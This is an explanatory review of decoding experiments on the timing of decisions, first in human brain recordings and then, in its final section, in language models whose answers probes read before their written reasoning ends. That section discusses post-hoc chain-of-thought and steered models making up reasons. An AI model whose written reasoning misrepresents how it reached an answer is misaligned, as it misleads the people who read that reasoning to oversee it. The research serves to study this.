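The researchers also ran a control experiment in which one cue told seven people when to choose a hand and a later cue told them when to press. Frontopolar activity differed between left and right choices during the choosing phase, which links the region to choosing even when participants don't decide the timing. But the analysis began at the first cue, so it doesn't show whether earlier activity could have predicted the choice.

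The simulation doesn't refute the experiments, because nobody has shown that accuracy rose in these recordings for the same reason.

The other half of Rusconi and Valleriani's objection applies fully to all three studies, because the classifiers were given only epochs that led to a choice. The recordings also contain long stretches of waiting, but the researchers did not report how often the "left" or "right" patterns appeared in them without a matching choice soon afterwards. In the arithmetic study, the regions that carried information about what people would choose held no detectable information about when they would choose, so activity in those regions alone would not have shown that a choice was coming. Another region did carry information about the timing.

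Rusconi and Valleriani called for a reanalysis to estimate the unconditioned mutual information, but no one seems to have published such an estimate for any of these recordings.

### Could the scanner have picked up the previous choice?

Another objection is that the classifier could be using a trace of the previous choice that remains in brain activity. People are bad at producing random sequences and usually alternate too often, so knowing the last choice helps in guessing the next one.

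In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) gave 20 students the left-right task without a scanner and trained the same kind of classifier to predict each press from the previous one alone. Among the 12 students who met the 2008 study's standard for balanced choices, the classifier was 61.6 percent accurate, about the same as classifiers trained on brain scans. In a similar experiment on adding and subtracting, accuracy was 64.1 percent.

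When Lages and Jaworska included all but one of the students in the left-right task, accuracy fell to 55.4 percent, which was not significantly above chance. Selecting people with balanced choices may therefore favour people who alternate, since alternating is an easy way to keep choices balanced, but the samples are too small to be sure.

A sequence can be predictable even if it contains equal numbers of each choice. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) gives the example S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S, where A is adding and S is subtracting. Each appears five times, but subtracting follows adding in three cases out of five, and adding follows subtracting in three out of four. Someone who always predicted a switch would be right six times out of nine.

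Haynes's group then used each choice a person had made in the scanner to predict the next one, with a rule learned from that person's other runs (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013, *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*). Average accuracy was 64 percent for the button choices and 62 percent for the arithmetic choices. In the button study, 11 of the 12 people switched buttons more often than they repeated a choice, and individual accuracy ranged from 36 to 75 percent.

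Allefeld and colleagues also report that the sequences had an entropy of about 0.94 bits per choice for the buttons and 0.965 for the arithmetic, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Even with entropy this close to 1 bit, someone can guess more than 60 percent of the choices correctly.

Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing their 64 percent accuracy directly with the 60 percent from brain scans, because their figure is for single choices and the other is for combined patterns. This difference makes the scans look worse as a forecasting tool. Someone who remembered only the last button pressed could predict nearly two in three individual presses without a scanner. To show that brain activity adds anything, researchers would have to combine it with the last choice and predict better than they could from the last choice alone. None of the three studies includes that test.

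### What shifting the labels can rule out

Matching accuracies don't show that the brain scans reflected the previous choice, and Lages and Jaworska say that their results aren't enough to dismiss the brain-imaging findings. The timing also seems to count against a leftover trace of that choice. In the 2008 study, accuracy rose with time since the previous button press, whereas a fading trace should have made it fall. In the experiment by Bode and colleagues, the informative period began about 15 seconds after the end of the previous trial.

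Lages and Jaworska answer that the gaps between choices vary, and that short gaps were more common than long ones in their own data. Some epochs may therefore have begun soon after the previous press. Lages and colleagues also suggest that people may recall their last choice just before making the next, in which case information about it would disappear and then return.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested whether the decoded activity reflected the previous choice rather than the upcoming one. They repeated the decoding with the labels shifted by one trial, so that the classifier had to identify the previous choice from the activity before the current one. If that activity reflected only the previous choice, accuracy should have gone up. It was not significantly above chance in any region, for either the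 button choices or the arithmetic choices. When the researchers pooled the regions in each study, accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming choice than for the previous one.

A non-significant result does not prove that a trace was absent, because with 12 or 17 people and about 20 combined patterns from each, the analysis could easily have missed a weak one. The comparison between upcoming and previous choices also slightly favours the upcoming choice, because the researchers looked only at regions they had picked for being able to decode it there.

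But a weak trace of the previous press would not explain the findings. In the button study, people switched about 65 percent of the time, so the presses before a group of left presses were roughly 65 percent right and 35 percent left. Most of the trace would cancel out when those trials were combined. By a rough calculation, decoding the upcoming press with 60 percent accuracy from only what remained would require decoding the previous press with about 80 percent accuracy. Soon points out that accuracy stayed below 80 percent even in the motor cortex after the press, where left and right differed most clearly.

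By the same calculation, if the previous press was decodable with 60 percent accuracy and the test missed it, that would raise accuracy for the upcoming press to only about 53 percent. The reply by Soon and colleagues is therefore convincing against the claim that the classifier decoded only the previous choice. But the previous choice could still have contributed a few percentage points, which matters when the whole effect is between 7 and 10 points.

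Lages and colleagues had recommended a more direct test: running the classifier separately on trials that followed a left press and trials that followed a right press. Within each group the previous choice is always the same, so it can't help the classifier. Soon and colleagues did not report this analysis. It would have been difficult with their data, because splitting the ten choices in each run by both the present and the previous press leaves two or three of each kind.

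The shifted analysis also does not show that the activity was part of making a decision. Soon and colleagues accept that the previous trial must influence the next in some way, because choices do not arise from nothing. Someone who has just pressed left twice might be inclined towards the right for the next 20 seconds. Activity that reflected this inclination would predict the next choice better than it identified the last one, which is the pattern they found, but the person could still change their mind.

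### A later test with scalp electrodes

Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues report more recent evidence on left-right choices in *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity*, a 2023 conference abstract whose results they call preliminary. They recorded EEG while people pressed a left or right button at a time fixed in advance. In one condition, a cue indicated which button to press. In another, people chose beforehand, and in a third they waited until the last possible moment to choose.

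When people chose at the last moment, a classifier distinguished left from right no better than chance until very close to the movement, even though the averaged EEG had begun to change a second or more before the press. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues suggest that this early change reflects a general readiness to move rather than a choice of side. Because the experiment fixed the time of the press, the participants' own timing could not have created early left-right decoding.

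This result doesn't contradict the fMRI studies. EEG records activity through the skull, which blurs the fine patterns the fMRI classifiers relied on. People who wait until the last moment to choose may also differ from people who wait for an urge. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the accuracies, so it is hard to judge how small an effect the researchers could have detected.

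In the condition where people chose beforehand, they already knew which button they would press, but the classifier could identify it only from about 600 milliseconds before the movement. A choice can therefore exist for some time without being decodable from the EEG, so the failure to decode last-moment choices earlier does not show when people made them.

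## What happens when epochs that end in an action are compared with epochs that do not?

Haynes's group trained its fMRI classifiers only on epochs that led to a choice, so the results could not show whether the classifiers could tell that a press was coming. Testing that requires a matched no-event control, meaning epochs recorded with the same timing and conditions but without a press at the end. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of epoch with EEG and found that a classifier could barely distinguish them until about a tenth of a second before the press.

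### A slideshow with and without presses

Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared. On manual trials, people looked at the picture for at least about three seconds, without counting, and then pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, they only watched, and the computer changed the slide after a delay that it drew at random from the same person's waiting times on manual trials. Both kinds of epoch therefore ended in a slide change after a similar wait, but only manual epochs ended in a button press.

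Each person completed between 350 and 1,400 trials, half of each kind. The researchers aligned the epochs to the slide change and trained a separate classifier on each half-second window of activity, moving the window forward 20 milliseconds at a time. They plotted each AUC at the end of its window, so each point on the curve used only activity recorded up to that time.

The classifier used boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. Each rule tests whether a single measurement, such as the change in voltage at one electrode over a tenth of a second, is above or below a cut-off. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the epochs that the latest rule misclassified, then selects the rule that does best with the new weights. The researchers ran 200 rounds. They had chosen this method and its settings using earlier recordings from three other people.

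### The drift began before the decoding did

The averaged voltage over the left motor cortex drifted negative before presses, as it usually does. Researchers disagree about how to date the start of such a drift, so Jeay-Bizot and colleagues used three methods and applied the same three to the AUC curve:

| Method | Start of the averaged drift | Start of above-chance decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Last crossing of the baseline level ("by eye") | 1.13 s before the press | 0.44 s before |
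| Point that takes in 90% of the area under the curve, counting back from the press | 0.77 s before | 0.34 s before |
| First of three time points in a row that differ significantly from baseline (t-test) | 0.53 s before | 0.10 s before |

Just after the press, the AUC reached 0.87. The disappearance of the picture can't explain that, because it happened on both kinds of trial.

Decoding began even later in most individuals than in the group average. The median person's AUC did not rise reliably above 0.5 until 20 milliseconds after the press. Three people with unusually early decoding made the average curve rise earlier. Without them, the start estimated by the t-test method was 20 milliseconds before the press.

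The voltage also drifted before automatic slide changes, when nobody pressed anything. Judged by eye, the drift began 1.01 seconds before the change, almost as early as the drift before a press, but the t-test method put its start at only 0.22 seconds before. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues note that such slow potentials often appear when people expect something to happen. Some of the drift before a press may therefore come from expecting the next picture rather than from preparing to move.

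To test the drift directly, the researchers trained a simpler classifier on only the slope of the voltage at each of 23 electrodes. Until the slide changed, it did about as well as the boosted classifier, so it too was close to chance for most of the time before the press.

A slideshow isn't the standard task in this field, so three more people did a version closer to Libet's experiment. On manual trials they waited for an urge to move and acted on it, and on automatic trials they let each urge pass until the trial ended. The results looked much the same, although three people are too few for a firm conclusion.

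### Using the start of the epoch as the control

Earlier studies usually compared the activity just before a movement with activity from the beginning of the same epoch. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues did the same with their own data, using the window from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the press as the "no movement" example. Decoding then seemed to begin about one second earlier than with the automatic trials by one measure, and almost two seconds earlier by another.

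The researchers got a similar early rise from two sets of simulated data. One came from the leaky stochastic accumulator, with each trial aligned to the moment of crossing the threshold. The other was pink noise, random fluctuations in which slow changes are larger than fast ones. When they instead randomly labelled half of the simulated trials "manual" and half "automatic", the AUC stayed around 0.5 because both halves came from the same process.

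The early rise in accuracy depends on the signal's autocorrelation. In the accumulator data, every trial is at the threshold at time zero and usually lower three seconds earlier, so a classifier can easily tell the two moments apart. Activity changes slowly, so it is already fairly close to the threshold shortly before the crossing, and the classifier succeeds there too, as it did with the random walker.

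Pink noise needs a further explanation, because its trials do not end in any event. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues say that in a slowly changing signal, values differ more the further apart they are in time. But over many trials, unprocessed pink noise looks the same at every moment, so a classifier could not tell early windows from late ones unless something made one moment different from the rest.

A routine step in EEG analysis can make early and late windows distinguishable. Researchers subtract from each epoch its own average over an early period, called the baseline, to remove slow drifts in the electrodes. In the slideshow data, the baseline ran from 4 to 3 seconds before the slide change, and the "no movement" window began where it ended. Just after the baseline, a slow signal is still close to zero. Later it has drifted up in some trials and down in others. Its average across trials is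 still zero, but its spread has grown, so a classifier can label a window "late" whenever the signal is far from zero.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Take a randomly fluctuating signal with a relaxation time of two seconds and subtract from each epoch its value three seconds before the end. If s is the signal's normal spread (its standard deviation), then d seconds after the baseline moment the spread is

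spread = s × √(2(1 − e^(−d/2)))

If the values follow a bell curve and the classifier scores each one by its distance from zero, its AUC is

AUC = (2/π) × arctan(late spread / early spread)

With the early comparison taken 2.5 seconds before the end, this gives:

| Time before the end of the epoch | Spread (normal = 1) | AUC against the early moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 s | 0.89 | 0.59 |
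| 1 s | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 0 s | 1.25 | 0.69 |

The curve rises steadily toward the end of the epoch, although nothing happens then. A control epoch with the same timing would have the same spread at each moment, so comparing the two would give an AUC of 0.5 throughout.

### Could the classifier have missed an early signal?

The journal eLife published the slideshow study as a preprint with two reviews and no revision, so the researchers' only answers to the reviewers are those already in the paper. One reviewer mainly objects that the study treats a non-significant result in 15 people as evidence of no effect. The average AUC was slightly above 0.5 well before the last tenth of a second, and the averaged voltages on manual and automatic trials seemed to separate about half a second before the press. A larger study might have shown that both differences were real.

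Jeay-Bizot and colleagues answer that their classifier worked very well around the press and picked up slow changes early when they used the start of the epoch as the control. They also found that using more than about 300 trials per person did not improve the results. The reviewer reasonably replies that a method that can detect a large difference may still miss a small one.

The comparison could easily have missed a signal that gave an AUC of 0.52, or a stronger one present in only a few people. By a rough calculation, guessing alone would give a person with 350 trials an AUC with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A signal that identified single trials correctly 55 percent of the time would give an AUC of about 0.57. If everyone had such a signal, the average over 15 people should have shown it clearly.

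The researchers also report strong evidence that decoding began later than the averaged drift, with the data about 190 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. But the two measures differ in sensitivity. Averaging hundreds of trials removes most of the noise, while the classifier sorts trials one at a time, so a weak signal could appear in the average long before the classifier could use it.

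People knew they were going to press as soon as the word "manual" appeared. While the word was on the screen, the classifier could tell the two conditions apart, with individual AUCs peaking at about 0.65. A few seconds later it could not, although people presumably still remembered which kind of trial they were in. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that the brain probably still held this information in a form that EEG did not pick up. EEG could have missed an early commitment to press in the same way. This does not undermine their narrower claim that the drift researchers had taken as a sign of early commitment did not predict a press.

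Both reviewers point out that the conditions differ in whether people move as well as in whether they have committed to moving. The researchers reply that extra differences could only have made the trials easier to tell apart, so they can't explain why the trials weren't distinguishable. This is mostly right, but two differences can cancel out. If people anticipated the slide change more strongly when they had no control over it, the resulting drift on automatic trials could have hidden a drift from preparation on manual ones.

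One reviewer adds that a late decision would also have been compatible with early decoding. In the accumulator model, activity helps predict a movement before the decision is made. The late onset of decoding is therefore evidence against an early commitment visible in EEG, but it doesn't specifically support the accumulator model.

The same reviewer criticises the processing of the recordings. The paper says the EEG was referenced to the average of all electrodes during recording, but the equipment does not do this, and failing to do it afterwards would leave a lot of electrical noise in the data. The researchers also reduced the sampling rate from 2,048 to 500 measurements a second, which can distort the signal because 2,048 is not a multiple of 500. Extra noise would hide weak early signals in particular. The paper addresses these criticisms only indirectly, by reporting the same result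 in recordings made with different equipment at the laboratory near Paris.

The reviewer's last technical point is that the useful information might be older than the AUC curve suggests, because each window covers half a second. The AUC plotted at 0.1 seconds before the press, for example, uses activity from as early as 0.6 seconds before. This is less serious than it sounds, because activity from 0.4 seconds before the press also falls inside the windows that end 0.3 seconds before it, and the classifier did little better than chance on those. In the Paris data, the researchers also tried windows that kept all the earlier activity, up to three seconds, and found no improvement.

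### Decisions decoded from single neurons

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues say that an early commitment might still exist "at the level of individual neurons". For *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) had already recorded 1,019 individual neurons in 12 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt it. The reported time of the urge was, on average, 193 milliseconds before the press.

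The researchers aligned the recordings to the reported urge and trained a classifier to distinguish activity at each moment from activity 2.5 to 2.1 seconds before the urge. With 37 neurons from one session, the classifier was 73 percent accurate half a second before the urge. With 512 neurons pooled from different patients and treated as if they came from one brain, it was nearly 90 percent accurate half a second before the urge and over 70 percent accurate one second before.

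These figures are much higher than anything from fMRI, but they measure only how well late and early parts of an epoch that ends in an urge can be told apart. Fried and colleagues had no epochs in which a patient waited and felt no urge. They also trained a classifier to find the time of the urge, which it did in 98 percent of trials, on average 152 milliseconds too early. But every stretch of recording they gave it contained an urge, so the result doesn't show how often it would have reported one when there was none.

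Slow drift alone can't explain their findings. In the medial frontal lobe, 128 of 760 neurons changed their firing before the reported times of the urge. When the researchers moved those times at random, far fewer neurons seemed to do so. The classifier reached 70 percent accuracy 840 milliseconds before the urge when it used 180 neurons from the medial frontal lobe, but only 80 milliseconds before when it used 180 from the temporal lobe. The frontal activity was therefore related to the urge. However, it might have risen and fallen in the same way at other times without producing an urge, and only recordings from those times could show whether it did.

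### Detecting movements from the scalp

Engineers who build devices for paralysed people want to detect movements before they start. In *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals*, Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012) asked eight healthy people to rest a hand on a button, listen for a sound that told them which target to reach for, wait at least two seconds, and then reach whenever they liked. The classifier learned to distinguish the half second before the sound from a half second shortly before the reach. It detected reaches above chance from an average of 460 milliseconds before the hand left the button, and at its best it detected 76 percent of them. *Self-paced Movement Intention Detection from Human Brain Signals*, the related conference paper that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues cite, gives the same 460 milliseconds.

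The two periods differed in more than whether people were about to move. Before the sound, people didn't know the target and weren't allowed to reach, so the classifier could have learned to detect waiting to move rather than starting to move. But in five of the eight people, the classifier made few detections during the two seconds after the sound, when they knew the target but still had to wait.

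The lead time is also shorter than it looks, because the arm muscles became active about 263 milliseconds before the hand left the button, only about 200 milliseconds after the detection. Lew and colleagues kept only fluctuations slower than one per second, using a filter that draws on data from both before and after each moment. Such a filter can smear a signal backwards in time by a few tenths of a second, which could account for much of the remaining lead. Lew and colleagues themselves suggested that adding trials without movement would improve the detector.

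### False alarms in live prediction

The surest way to test whether a signal predicts movements is to run a detector live. The live test includes all the moments when the person is only waiting, so poorly chosen control epochs in the training data can't inflate its result, though they can make the detector worse.

In *Prediction of human voluntary movement before it occurs*, Bai, Rathi and colleagues (2011) made this comparison with seven people who extended a wrist whenever they liked. They trained a detector on two sessions to predict movement from a weakening of certain brain rhythms, then tested it on a third. Its predictions came an average of 0.62 seconds before the muscles became active. The review *How capable is non-invasive EEG data of predicting the next movement?* reports that 75 percent of all predictions were true positives, which would mean that one in four was false.

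This result fits least well with the slideshow experiment, in which decoding began half a second later. One possible reason is that people in the wrist experiment repeated the same movement, so brain activity left over from the last movement may have helped to show when the next was due. Another is that the detector responded to an inclination to move that people didn't always act on. After some false alarms, they told Bai and colleagues they had been thinking about moving.

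Even a low rate of false alarms adds up during a long wait. In a second experiment with four people, two of them recovering from strokes, Lew and colleagues found that the classifier detected about 80 percent of reaches at its best and wrongly signalled a reach in 10 to 20 percent of earlier windows for all but one person. If someone waits five seconds, or ten half-second windows, the first nine windows would produce 0.9 to 1.8 false alarms on average. The last would produce 0.8 correct ones, so at least half of the alarms would be false.

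Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?* describes an experiment in which Matthias Schultze-Kraft, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, including Rusconi, used a game to test live prediction. A computer monitored people's EEG for readiness potentials, and they earned points by pressing a button before it could show a stop signal. They could cancel the movement if the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, but if it came later, they moved anyway. Rusconi and Valleriani later cited the experiment in defence of their random-walk model.

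When no movement followed a stop signal, the person might have cancelled a movement or might not have been about to move, so a false alarm can look like a successful cancellation. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that discusses the experiment, concludes that people could cancel a movement even after the readiness potential had begun. The review adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell on a given trial whether the person has passed it.

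Jeay-Bizot and colleagues found that decoding began only about 100 milliseconds before the press, and they regard people's ability to cancel so late as consistent with this. They also point out that live detectors have rarely given more than 0.7 seconds of warning and that false alarms have limited their performance.

### Looking for readiness potentials at other times

If the readiness potential comes from random fluctuations that sometimes lead to a movement, similar fluctuations should appear when no movement follows. Travers, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2020), in *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?*, searched existing EEG recordings for such fluctuations, using the shape of the readiness potential as a template.

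The search found similar shapes at other times, but also in simulated noise with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as ordinary EEG. Travers and colleagues therefore counted these events as false positives. They concluded that genuine readiness potentials occur only just before self-initiated actions, which counts against a purely random origin. Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* notes that Aaron Schurger, who proposed the random-fluctuation model, co-wrote the paper.

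This conclusion is compatible with the slideshow study, on which Schurger also worked, if the readiness potential occurs only before actions but is too weak to recognise on a single trial. Such a signal would seem to predict actions, but ordinary noise takes the same shape so often that someone watching the EEG live would get many false alarms, even though a movement followed every genuine readiness potential.

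The template search is also weaker evidence against the random-fluctuation model than its conclusion implies. In that model, the readiness potential is an average of slow noise fluctuations, selected because a movement followed them. Fluctuations that led to a movement could have the same shape as those that didn't, so finding that shape in simulated noise doesn't show that the two kinds have different causes.

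## Does decoding a language model's answer early show that it has decided?

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict the answer from a model's internal activity while it is still reasoning, and some have concluded that the model had already decided. If they are right, the written reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer and could mislead people who read it to check on the model.

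A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The classifiers, called probes, take hidden states as input and are usually trained to predict the model's final answer or whether that answer is correct.

Researchers again have to choose which moments to compare. Some count tokens back from the answer, which is a form of event-locking. Others use a fixed point in the prompt (the text that poses the question) or count forward from the start of the reasoning. Both are closer to stimulus-locking, because researchers can find the point without knowing how the reasoning ends.

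### Counting back from the answer

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports tests on puzzles with several candidate answers, where guessing would be right about 18 percent of the time. The researchers lined up the model Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning on the first mention of the answer in its conclusion, then measured how well a probe could read the answer at different distances from that point:

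| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

One token before the answer, the model's hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to produce the answer's name. The probe may be detecting that next word, so the rise in its accuracy over the last few tokens may not reflect a decision forming.

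To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one to identify the candidate about to appear and the other to identify the final answer.

| Model | Candidate about to appear | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
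| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The next candidate to appear is always a wrong answer, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right answer would have one fewer option to guess from. Chance is therefore higher for the next candidate than for the final answer. After subtracting chance from each score, the probes did about 70 percentage points better on the next candidate than on the final answer for Qwen, and about 58 points better for Llama. In Qwen, the pattern held from layer 20 to the last layer, so it does not arise only where the model has to produce its next token.

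A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To test this, the researchers added the right answer's representation to the hidden states at full strength, at a tenth and at about a thirtieth, and retrained the probe each time. On Qwen, the probe scored 97.5, 31.7 and 24.9 percent, compared with 22.1 percent when they added nothing. It would have detected even a fairly faint signal of this kind, but it could still have missed an answer that the model represents in some other way.

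The researchers kept only runs in which the model first named a wrong candidate and then ended with the correct answer, which left 353 runs for Qwen. Qwen solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles, so dropping its errors removed very few runs. But because the model's choice matches the correct answer in every run they kept, the experiment can't show what a probe would read before the model gives a wrong answer.

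The same study also found a case where the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. It gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and used a probe that weighs all the reasoning so far, rather than a single token. The comparison again used moments when the next option the model would mention was not its final answer. The probe's accuracy beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat that baseline by 40 points for the final answer.

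This probe followed the model's own answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time. However, the 63 and 23 points don't measure how much information the hidden states hold about each target, because the next option keeps changing during a run and is therefore harder to learn than the final answer, which stays the same.

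The model, the questions, the positions and the probe all differ between the two experiments, so nobody knows which difference reverses the result. The researchers tried to compare both models on both tasks, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. A high score for the answer can reflect the next word in one setting and the eventual answer in another, and researchers can't tell which without testing for both.

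### Dating a commitment backward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment without a probe, using the model's own probabilities. In their main task, Qwen3-4B filled in a five-line template to work out whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the last line had to be a verdict of yes or no. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

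where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue from there with a final line saying yes. A δ of 2 means that the model favours yes over no with about 88 percent probability. The commitment time is the earliest token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it never switches sides before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the answer.

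In four versions of the task, the answer came after 37 to 54 tokens on average, and the average lead was 17 to 31 tokens. In a stricter repeat of the experiment, the lead fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens.

This definition can be applied only after the run is over, and a preference that wandered at random would also have a lead. If a model has a 10 percent chance at each token of switching its preference between yes and no, and answers with whichever it favours at the last line, the final stretch without a switch lasts 10 tokens on average. Yet ten tokens before the answer, the model's preference matches its final answer only 55 percent of the time. The lead in this example measures how slowly the preference changes, much like the random walker's relaxation time.

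Zhang and colleagues tested the difference with a simple live rule that stopped as soon as δ passed 2 in either direction, provided that the latest three values (or all of them, if there were fewer than three) favoured the same answer. In the three versions that asked about even sums, the preference switched sides between two and seven times per run. The rule stopped at almost the first token and matched the final answer 51 or 52 percent of the time. In the fourth version, which asked which of two sums was larger, the early preference identified by the same rule matched the final answer 95 percent of the time.

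They also tuned four rules for predicting the answer live on some runs of the stricter experiment and tested them on others. The rules were right 90 to 100 percent of the time, 6 to 18 tokens before the answer. But three of them made predictions only when the response was at least about two-thirds complete. Someone watching live can recognize that point only because the template fixes the response's length.

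Another problem is that the template made the model write, on the line before the verdict, whether the total was even or odd. Part of the lead therefore covers text in which the answer already appears in other words. Zhang and colleagues say that their measure is neither an automatic live detector nor a measure of what the model believes.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They place the commitment boundary at the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. Every run has a largest rise, so finding one proves little, but its size is more informative. When gpt-oss-20b worked on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 percent of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13 to 23 percent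 of the way through a Gemma model's.

The researchers kept only runs in which the model could not answer correctly straight away and reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run they studied therefore contained a large rise in confidence at some point, and the selection excluded easy questions, on which a model might commit to an answer before it starts reasoning.

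They call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers in that part, the model kept its answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when they altered the part before it. When they altered half the numbers, the model kept its answer 72 percent of the time for the later part and 27 percent for the earlier part. The later reasoning clearly matters less, but altering half its numbers still changed more than one answer in four.

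Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise the boundary while the model was still reasoning, which is a better test of prediction. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the probe responded within two sentences of the boundary in 92 percent of runs and too early in 6 percent. For the Gemma model, the figures were 62 and 16 percent, and the probe missed the boundary in a quarter of runs.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

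Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small models on four kinds of two-choice question, using 500 questions of each kind for training and 500 for testing. The order of the options varied at random, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning, not just its letter.

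| Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where written reasoning generally helped the most. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on those questions from 65 to 90 percent.

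This design avoids event-locking. Every prompt contains the colon, regardless of the answer or the length of the reasoning, and the researchers discarded only answers they could not parse. Someone watching live could use the probe before the model had written a word. The probes can therefore forecast the answer, which the left-right classifiers in the brain-imaging studies could not do.

A good forecast can still come from the question rather than from a decision the model has made. For example, one of the sports questions is whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Someone who follows football could predict the answer without looking inside the model.

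However, the probes detect more than the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8 percent of the anachronism questions correctly, so always predicting that the model would answer correctly would give an AUC of about 0.88. The probe's AUC was 0.999, so it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes. This could be because the model forms an initial answer and keeps it, or because some questions have misleading features that a classifier could learn to recognise from the text alone.

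*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that probes in general may detect only the question's topic, length or keywords. How well the question alone predicts the result depends on the subject. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question predicted whether a model would answer correctly, with an AUC of 0.74 on a set of varied reasoning problems but only 0.53 on medical ones. Di Cicco's probe for programming tasks may have the same problem, since some tasks are visibly harder than others.

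Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answers by shifting the hidden states along the direction the probe had learned, at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than equally strong shifts in random directions, and the models often made up reasons for their new answers. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction therefore affects the answer. But the shifts continued while the model wrote the answer itself, so they may have changed its choice of words at the end rather than a commitment it had made at the start. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that the probe detects general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

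Two other tests address commitment more directly. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20 percent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need to reason to reach the same answer. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed the other way, all five models changed more than half of their answers to the anachronism questions, on which the probes were almost perfect. The answers were highly predictable as long as the models wrote their usual reasoning, but different reasoning could still change them.

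Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar result for models that can call outside tools. A probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the hidden states reversed 7 to 79 percent of these choices, depending on the model and the test. Here too, the request may make it obvious whether the model needs a tool.

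Early decoding does not always work. On the puzzles with several candidates, decoding the final answer at the end of the prompt was no more accurate than guessing (17.8 percent versus 18.0 percent), although the model went on to solve nearly all of them.

### Counting forward from the start of the reasoning

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 and 76 percent accuracy whether the final answer would be correct. David concludes that a model assesses its own chances of success very early.

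The probe predicts whether the model will be right, not what it will answer, so it could work even if the model had not yet chosen an answer. It could also work by recognising hard problems. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would be right 76.5 percent of the time, with an AUC of about 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than which group a problem belonged to. That extra information could still be about difficulty, because each group combines two levels of difficulty and problems at the same level also vary.

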